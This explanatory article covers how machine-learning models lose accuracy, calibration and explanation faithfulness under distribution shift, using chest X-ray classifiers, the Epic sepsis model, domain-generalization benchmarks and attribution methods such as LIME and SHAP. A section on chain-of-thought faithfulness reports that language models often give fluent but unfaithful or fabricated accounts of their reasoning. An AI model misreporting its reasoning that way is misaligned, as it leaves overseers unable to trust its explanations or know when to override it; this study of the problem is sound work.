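# Preserving the Reliability and Interpretability of AI Models in New Settings

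## What changes when a model moves to a new setting

Developers usually train and test a machine-learning model on different examples from the same body of data. Researchers who want to explain the model also tend to fit and check their explanation methods on a single collection of data. But the model may then be used in a new setting, as when a hospital runs it on its own patients, a company gives it longer documents or text in another language, or an engineer retrains it for a different job. After such a move, the model may make more errors than its tests suggested, and the explanations that come with its answers may no longer describe it accurately. Either problem can occur without the other, so researchers have to measure them separately.

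### A pneumonia classifier changes hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. A model trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images.

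The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The Mount Sinai network put about 20 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order at Mount Sinai and about 28 in 100 at NIH.

Mount Sinai is the *source setting* here, the data and conditions the developers used to train and test the model. NIH is the *target setting*, the new data and conditions in which the model has to work, which many papers call "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A *distribution shift* is any difference between the statistics of the two settings. Both settings can be within the same institution. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency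 images with black and white swapped. Zech and colleagues noticed the swap only when they looked through the images by hand.

A model does not always lose accuracy when it moves to a new setting. Zech and colleagues found a clear loss in three of five comparisons. One of the two exceptions was the Mount Sinai network at Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected. More recently, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and found substantial losses on the collections that a network had not trained on. A score at a new hospital can also rise, because it depends on the labels as well as the model. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta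 and Cambria (2026) moved a network from NIH to other hospitals. Its average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The researchers attributed the rise to better labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

AUROC also doesn't measure changes in the level of the scores, because it depends only on their order. At Stanford, the same network still ranked cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82. But the level of the scores had shifted, so the cut-off that the researchers had chosen at NIH, which caught 42.4% of edema cases there, caught 0.8% at Stanford.

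### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input (the X-ray) and y for the correct answer (pneumonia or not). The statistics of a setting are then a joint distribution, which one can split in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students know, sets out:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and holds its partner fixed.

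In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and most of its images came from portable scanners that staff wheel to people too unstable to travel. Indiana's patients averaged 50, and all of them were outpatients. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the scanner, which records the same anatomy differently. They point out that if only the patients differ, a good predictor should in principle carry over unchanged. This requires training data that covers the kinds of patient who turn up later, because a network learns P(y|x) only for images like those it trained on.

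**Label shift** is a change in how often each answer is correct, P(y), while P(x|y) stays the same. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off separately at each hospital so that the Mount Sinai network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the images above the cut-off, 48% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Nearly all of this drop is due to the disease being rarer at NIH. If the network had kept its Mount Sinai false-alarm rate (57% of images without pneumonia), the NIH figure would still have been about 2%. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so when the disease becomes rarer, a patient with the same X-ray is less likely to have it.

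In **concept shift**, the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), changes while P(x) stays the same. The labelling software for Mount Sinai marked an image as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two hospitals' labels were stricter, so an identical X-ray with an identical report could count as pneumonia in Mount Sinai's collection and as healthy in another. Castro and colleagues regard this as the kind of shift with no clear remedy, because without assumptions about how the definition changed, someone may have to label the data again. Label shift is easier to correct, because a developer who knows the new frequency of the disease can reweight the training examples to match it.

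Papers use terms such as label shift in slightly different ways. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with a class of object that was absent from the training data.

Moving a model to a new setting usually involves more than one kind of shift. Zech and colleagues attribute the 34.2% at Mount Sinai to both sicker patients and looser labelling, so the figure reflects both label shift and concept shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found that all five categories of shift that Castro and colleagues use for medical images were relevant when a model was moved from Duke University to other sites. For example, the share of malignant cases was 46% in the Duke test data, 26% at Emory University and over 99% in a third collection.

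### New inputs, or a new model

A network is a function f with weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. When a hospital installs a finished classifier, θ stays the same but the input x comes from a new distribution. When an engineer fine-tunes a network (trains it further on data for a particular job) or compresses it to save memory, θ changes.

The pneumonia networks moved to a new setting twice, and their weights changed only the first time. Zech and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects, and fine-tuned them on X-rays. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals.

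The difference matters a good deal for explanations. Suppose someone had catalogued what each internal unit of the photograph network responds to. If the network is then given unfamiliar photographs, the catalogue still describes the right network, but it may not cover the parts that the new photographs activate. If the network is instead fine-tuned on X-rays, the catalogue describes the network as it was before fine-tuning, and researchers would have to measure how much of it still holds.

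### Reliability and faithfulness

*Reliability* means that a model is right as often as expected and that its confidence scores match how often it is right (calibration). Checking reliability requires only the model's outputs and enough correct answers to compare them with.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg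 worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, such as one given to a judge for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They add that the degree of faithfulness may vary across tasks and regions of the input space. A method could be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. If so, a good result in the source setting does not prove that the method will work well in the target setting.

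*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap for AI safety research, covers both reliability and interpretability. It names four problem areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems objectives that match human values) and external safety (risks in how people and institutions handle the systems). Robustness includes handling unusual events. In a shorter summary, *Unsolved ML safety problems*, Hendrycks (2021) wrote that current systems "become unreliable when faced with novel situations". Monitoring includes calibration, which the roadmap describes as a greater challenge on data unlike the training data. It also includes faithful explanation, which the roadmap found missing from the language models of the time, whose explanations were fluent but often wholly fabricated. The roadmap includes these monitoring problems because a person who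 supervises a model needs to know when to override it.

### Four combinations

A prediction can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, which gives four cases. The pneumonia network is again an example, this time with a heatmap meant to mark the regions behind each decision.

- **Right and faithful.** The network responds to a shadow in the lung, and the heatmap marks the shadow.
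- **Wrong and faithful.** The network responds to the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, flags a healthy patient, and the heatmap marks the token. This is a useful failure, because an engineer can see what to fix.
- **Wrong and unfaithful.** The network responds to the token while the heatmap marks the lung. The error may come to light when the patient turns out to be healthy, but the heatmap will send the engineer to the wrong place.
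- **Right and unfaithful.** The network responds to the token, the heatmap marks the lung, and the patient does have pneumonia.

The last case is the hardest to notice, since nothing in it prompts anyone to look. The answer checks out and the explanation is what a doctor would hope for. Then the model moves to a hospital where the token has no connection with the disease. (The example is hypothetical but not far-fetched. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images.)

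Two papers give different estimates of how common each case is. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the written reasoning of four language models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) counted the labels in the data released with *FaithCoT-Bench*.

| Answer and reasoning | Shen and colleagues | Angdembay and colleagues |
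|---|---|---|
| Right, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |

On these counts, between 14% and 23% of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning. This range is uncertain because the experts could not observe the models' internal processes and relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. They would have judged a smooth rationalization faithful because it leaves no such signs.

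Angdembay and colleagues also tested automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning, which worked better on right answers. A language model prompted to grade the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. None of the purely algorithmic detectors clearly beat guessing on wrong answers. So unfaithful reasoning behind a right answer is hard to notice because nobody has a reason to check it, but when someone does check, unfaithful reasoning behind a wrong answer is harder to detect with current detectors.

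None of the three papers discussed here supports inferring a model's faithfulness from its accuracy, or the reverse. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, which suggests some link. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistently clear association between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across datasets and models. *RFEval* (2026) used planted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer. A model whose reasoning governs its answers should then answer wrongly, and so be "faithfully wrong". After allowing for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found no detectable relation between accuracy and faithfulness. The three papers measure faithfulness in different ways, which may explain why their results differ.

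### Four kinds of explanation, and a test for them

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Examples include a heatmap on an X-ray and a text with its influential words highlighted. Software computes attributions afresh for each input, but some also need reference data, which may come from the source setting. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 NIH images as the background for one of their methods, even when they applied it to images from Stanford and Hanoi.

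A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, as Angdembay and colleagues caution about their own probes.

A *sparse dictionary* is a large set of directions learned without choosing a concept in advance. The method rebuilds each activation from a few of these directions, and researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name. The two main types are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Like a probe, a dictionary has its own training data and therefore its own source setting.

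A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The model itself supplies this explanation in ordinary language, so it is the easiest of the four to read, but that doesn't show that it is faithful.

The same basic check, the *removal test* (Jacovi and Goldberg call it erasure), applies to all four. A researcher deletes from the input whatever the explanation ranks as most important, runs the model again, and sees whether the output changes. If it does not, the explanation was probably wrong about what mattered. Deleting the parts ranked least important should leave the output unchanged. Besides deleting parts of the input, a researcher can subtract a probe's direction from the activations, turn off a dictionary feature, or remove a step from a chain of thought.

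The test works best if each part contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. If pneumonia shows in both lungs, deleting one lung from the image may leave the output unchanged even though the network used both. Something similar seems to happen with written reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues examined a score that removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer, so that a larger change should mean more faithful reasoning. Against the human labels, its AUROC was 0.349, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning higher. They tentatively suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has built a rationalization around one answer cannot. The labels are imperfect, but the reversal also appeared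 on examples where the researchers had planted hints and so knew which answers depended on them.

Deleting part of an input also moves the model to a new setting. Hospitals don't produce X-rays with a grey square where the lower lung should be, so the output may change more because of the square than because the lower lung is missing.

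## Why predictions and confidence scores fail after a move

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting even if its developers made no mistake in training or testing it. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the average error on the source data as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for the input xᵢ is from the correct answer yᵢ. The formula doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its output. If a mark left by a hospital's scanner predicts pneumonia as well as a shadow in the lung does, a network can reduce the loss just as much by using the mark.

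### Shortcut learning

Researchers call such a mark a *shortcut*, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the source setting but has no stable connection to that answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They add that psychologists, educators and linguists know of related problems, so shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including living ones.

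The X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected show how much a network can gain from a shortcut. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images, and a network could recognise the NIH images almost perfectly. If a developer pooled equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, each with its actual rate of pneumonia, a network could use the hospital alone to score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on new images from the same mixture without using any sign of disease.

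A single training step shows why the network can learn a scanner mark as readily as a lung shadow. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability of pneumonia. Each feature is +1 when it points to pneumonia and −1 when it points to health. All weights start at zero, so the initial probability is 50% for every patient. With the usual loss for probabilities, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of (y − 0.5) times the feature, where y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for health. If a feature agrees with the correct answer in 95% of patients, this average is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, whether the feature is a lung shadow or a scanner mark.

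If the mark is also easier to detect, training gives it more weight. Suppose the mark's input value is +2 or −2, twice the size of the shadow's. Its weight then changes by 0.9, while the shadow's changes by 0.45. Because the mark's weight is also multiplied by an input twice as large, its effect on the output grows four times as fast.

Image networks seem to prefer easy features. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews evidence that they may rely on background or texture and give different answers for the same object in different surroundings. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added noise designed to spoil training. Networks trained on those images did very poorly on test images, probably because the noise supplied a texture that was easier to learn than the objects. According to the same paper, this shortcut learning is hard to reduce when the collected data share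 a bias such as similar backgrounds.

### Two models with the same test score

Suppose a shortcut and a stable feature each match the correct answer for 95% of patients in the source setting. Sick and healthy patients are equally common, and the two features' errors are independent. Model A uses only the shortcut, and model B uses only the stable feature, so both are right for 95% of source patients. Both assign 95% confidence to every answer.

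In the target setting, the shortcut agrees with the answer for only 50% of patients. A is now right half the time, which is no better than guessing, while B is still right 95% of the time.

The developer would not have discovered the problem by running a larger test in the source setting. A and B give different answers for 9.5% of source patients (those for whom exactly one feature is wrong), and each model is right for half of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on source tests but behave differently elsewhere. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could produce A and B, and the developer would have no reason to prefer either.

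A tester who suspected the scanner mark could run a better test by collecting patients whose mark suggests one diagnosis and whose lungs show another. A's predictions would follow the mark every time. But this test works only if someone already knows which feature to suspect.

Real networks usually combine features, which can lower the loss. Suppose model C uses both features optimally. When they agree, its confidence is 99.7%. When they disagree, it picks an answer at random with 50% confidence. C is also right for 95% of source patients, but its average loss is about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for A or B, because its confidence is high where it is nearly always right and low where it is often wrong. Training therefore tends to add the shortcut even to a model that already uses the stable feature. In the target setting, C is right for 72.5% of patients.

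### Calibration error

Model A's confidence does not fall with its accuracy. The model computes its confidence from the input, using weights fixed during training, and the scanner mark is as clear in the target setting as before. Nothing in the image indicates that the mark has stopped predicting the disease.

The usual measure of this problem is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts N predictions into M bins by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

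ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(m) is the share that are correct, and conf(m) is their average confidence. All of A's predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is |0.95 − 0.95| = 0 in the source setting and |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.45 in the target setting. Because A's confidence stays at 0.95, its ECE rises by one percentage point for each point of accuracy it loses. If the shortcut agreed with the answer for 80% of target patients, the ECE would be 0.15.

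| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shortcut) | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0.45 |
| B (stable feature) | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| C (both) | 95% | 72.5% | 0 | 0.02 |

C loses 22.5 points of accuracy but stays almost calibrated, because the features now conflict for half of the patients and C's confidence is 50% for all of them. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that guessed at random with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

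Developers often adjust a model's confidence scores after training to match its accuracy. Adjusting them on source data cannot help A, because its scores are already correct there. With labelled data from the target setting, a developer could make A's scores accurate by lowering its confidence to 50%, but this would leave the model useless.

Other methods try to estimate a model's uncertainty more directly. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark that measures accuracy and calibration together, because they knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods under shift.

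### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 at regular intervals during a hospital stay. Epic had developed the model on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

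Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They used 38,455 stays at their hospital, which had not contributed to Epic's data, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

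The definition of sepsis had changed along with the hospital. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects concept shift, because the two groups were predicting different things. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

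The model also seems to have relied on a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, which predict sepsis well because a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. But an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the test also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

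The shortcut probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less is known about a patient earlier in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop might have happened without the shortcut, and reliance on doctors' decisions might explain the remaining 0.06.

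Results also varied a good deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three studies used overlapping periods at Michigan, so the average is weaker evidence than it looks. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients, had the two lowest AUROCs.

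Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can train on its own records before use. Three evaluations of it appeared in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. All four had trained version 2 on their own patients.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham and tested it on 198,494 later ones.
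- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area.

| Evaluation | Version | Local training | AUROC per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 11 sites | 1 | No | 0.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | No | 0.65 to 0.84 |
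| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions of sepsis | 2 | Yes | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, three hospitals | 2 | No | 0.86 |

Version 2 is clearly better, and this time the independent results roughly match Epic's own AUROC figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It also seems to depend less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues measured it against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. But when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate test, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

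It is less clear how much the local training contributed. The Boston version, which had no local training, did about as well per stay as the locally trained versions did elsewhere, which suggests that much of the gain came from the new model. But the hospitals differed, and none of these studies compared version 2 with and without local training on the same patients.

The cut-offs still did not transfer. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected. Even with a separate cut-off for each site, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

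Calculating one AUROC from a single score per hospital stay can also overstate how useful the model is to the staff who receive its alerts. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The locally trained versions did better on broadly similar measures (0.75 to 0.85 in the four health systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham), but the calculations differ too much to attribute the difference to local training.

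The Mass General Brigham study also measured how calibration changed when only the definition of the answer changed. The hospitals had trained the model on one definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues scored its predictions for the same patients against that definition and two others it had not been trained on. For a risk score, ECE compares the stated risk with the share of patients who turn out to have the condition. It was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the CDC's surveillance definition and 0.07 for a Medicare quality measure called SEP-1. The model's stated risks were therefore less accurate under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, even though it ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.89.

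These errors are large for a rare condition. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had an ECE of 0.029. The researchers warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Based on these figures, a doctor who read the scores as percentages would be badly misled.

As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

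### Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

Some training methods try to keep a model from using shortcuts. They need source data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and rely on the fact that a shortcut's connection with the answer often varies between them.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) divides the model into a part Φ that extracts features from the input and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. Training minimises the total error across the environments e, on condition that the same w is the best choice in each of them:

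minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argminᵥ Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every e

In the two-model example, suppose the shortcut's 95% agreement is the average of 98% at one source hospital and 92% at another. A model that uses the shortcut should state 98% confidence at the first hospital and 92% at the second. No single w gives both, so IRM rules the shortcut out. The stable feature passes because it agrees with the answer for 95% of patients at both hospitals. If the shortcut also agreed for 95% at both, IRM would not rule it out. The exact condition is also hard to enforce in a neural network, so developers usually add a penalty to the loss that grows as w moves away from the best choice in each environment.

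*Worst-group training* (often called GroupDRO, for group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error in whichever group the model does worst on:

minimise max_g R_g(θ) over θ

If the groups are the two hospitals, A's highest error is 8% and B's is 5%, so the method ranks B slightly ahead. B's lead is much larger if the developer puts all patients with a misleading scanner mark in their own group, because A is wrong for every patient in that group and B for only 5%. But to form the group, someone has to notice the mark and label the training data for it.

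*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a set of image collections and software for comparing such methods under equal conditions. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. A researcher trains a network on all the domains except one and tests it on the remaining one. No method significantly beat ordinary training, which these papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM also outperformed all previously published results. This suggests that some earlier gains came from comparison with poorly tuned baselines.

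Two later papers, *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), give figures for each collection. Where their tables overlap, the figures for these methods are identical, so neither set independently confirms the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the domain left out of training.

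| Collection | Ordinary training | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| RotatedMNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

ColoredMNIST, the dataset closest to the two-model example, consists of handwritten digits that researchers coloured so that the link between colour and answer changes from one domain to another. The special methods gained about half a percentage point on it, although this is where they should help if they help anywhere. Most of their deficit in the average comes from DomainNet, where both lost at least 7 points.

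Underspecification may be part of the reason. A developer has to choose settings for each method, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, using only source data. If a strong penalty and a weak one both give 95% on source data, the developer can't tell which will do better elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared choosing settings with held-out images from the training domains and choosing them by leaving out one training domain at a time. They found that held-out images gave better results across several collections and methods, but cautioned that this may still not be the right way to choose, since it did not help any method significantly beat ordinary training.

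Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that these results don't show that better methods are impossible. In the later tables, CORAL, a method that makes the statistics of the network's features similar across domains, averaged 71.8% over the first six collections, compared with 70.9% for ordinary training. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proposes a method that also did better than ordinary training on average, but argues that averages can mislead. A hospital may care more about how badly a model could do at an unlucky site, and collections with four or six domains are too small to measure that.

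On the benchmark, standard techniques for raising accuracy in the source setting were also very effective at raising it in the target setting. This is compatible with underspecification, because one model can be more accurate than another in every setting, even though two models with equal source accuracy may differ in other settings.

The comparisons date from 2020 to 2022, so they do not show how much of the gap remains for today's large pretrained models. These models have trained on far more varied data, which may help them do better on these collections. They may also have trained on images from the collections, so a developer would need to check the training data before treating any of the collections as a new setting.

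## Explanations by input features and by named concepts

An accurate feature attribution would give the scanner mark nearly all of the credit for model A's predictions. A tester who hadn't suspected the mark could then reject the model before a hospital used it. But moving a model to a new setting can undermine attributions in two ways. A summary of what the model relies on may stop applying when the inputs change. And many methods score a feature by blanking it out, which, like the removal test, gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

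### Three ways to compute an attribution

Suppose a network's probability of pneumonia depends on a lung shadow s and a scanner mark m, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

p = 0.1 + 0.2s + 0.4m + 0.2sm

A patient with neither feature gets a probability of 0.1, and a patient with both gets 0.9. The last term makes each feature have a larger effect when the other is present.

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input x. The software makes altered copies z of the input, usually by removing features, and runs the network f on each. It then looks for the linear model g that best reproduces the results:

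minimise Σ_z π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g) over g

The weight π_x(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) penalizes using many features. For the patient with both features, if the unaltered input has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature removed has 1/2, and the copy with both removed has 1/4, then the best fit without the penalty is g = 0.01 + 0.33s + 0.53m. The shadow's score is therefore 0.33 and the mark's is 0.53.

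*SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), averages the change that a feature makes when the software adds it to each possible subset S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S keep their values and the rest take a reference value. With a reference of 0 for both features, adding the shadow first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding it after the mark raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The shadow's score is the average increase, 0.30, and the same calculation gives the mark 0.50. The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the probabilities for this patient and the reference. Real inputs have too many subsets to try, so the software approximates the average.

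A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. For this patient it is 0.4 for the shadow and 0.6 for the mark. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x̄ to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In this example it gives 0.30 and 0.50, the same as SHAP.

The choice of reference matters more when a network is used in a new setting. Suppose a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark starts using the network, and a patient with a lung shadow gets a probability of 0.3. If the reference is someone with neither the shadow nor the mark, SHAP gives the shadow 0.2 and the mark 0. If the reference is a source patient with both, SHAP gives the shadow 0 and the missing mark −0.6. Both sets of scores are correct, but a doctor who didn't know which reference the software had used could easily misread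 them.

### Explanations summarised from source data

The network's weights are the same at the hospital without marks. But a developer who had summarised the network's behaviour on the source patients as "the mark counts most" would be wrong about every patient at this hospital.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a more extreme example. A network outputs yes whenever x₂ is at least zero, but an explanation predicts yes whenever x₁ is at least zero. If the two features are perfectly correlated in the source data, the explanation's *fidelity* (the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network) is 100%. If the features then become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

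The researchers measured how much fidelity real explanations lose, using records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two states, 19,000 pupils in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They fitted explanations of a five-layer network to data from one state, district or county and tested them on data from the other. The table shows fidelity before and after the move. MUSE describes the whole model with if-then rules, and ROPE is the researchers' own method.

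| Data | LIME | SHAP | MUSE | ROPE (several rule sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| School | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Health | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether old explanations carry over to new people. LIME and SHAP lost between 12% and 19% of their fidelity, and MUSE lost between 21% and 23%. To test LIME, they kept the explanations for a few representative people and applied the nearest one to each new person. The figures therefore don't cover the way people often use LIME, which is to generate a new explanation for each case.

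ROPE looks for the explanation E that stays closest to the network B when a small change δ to a few features makes the match as bad as possible:

minimise E_x [max_δ ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))] over E

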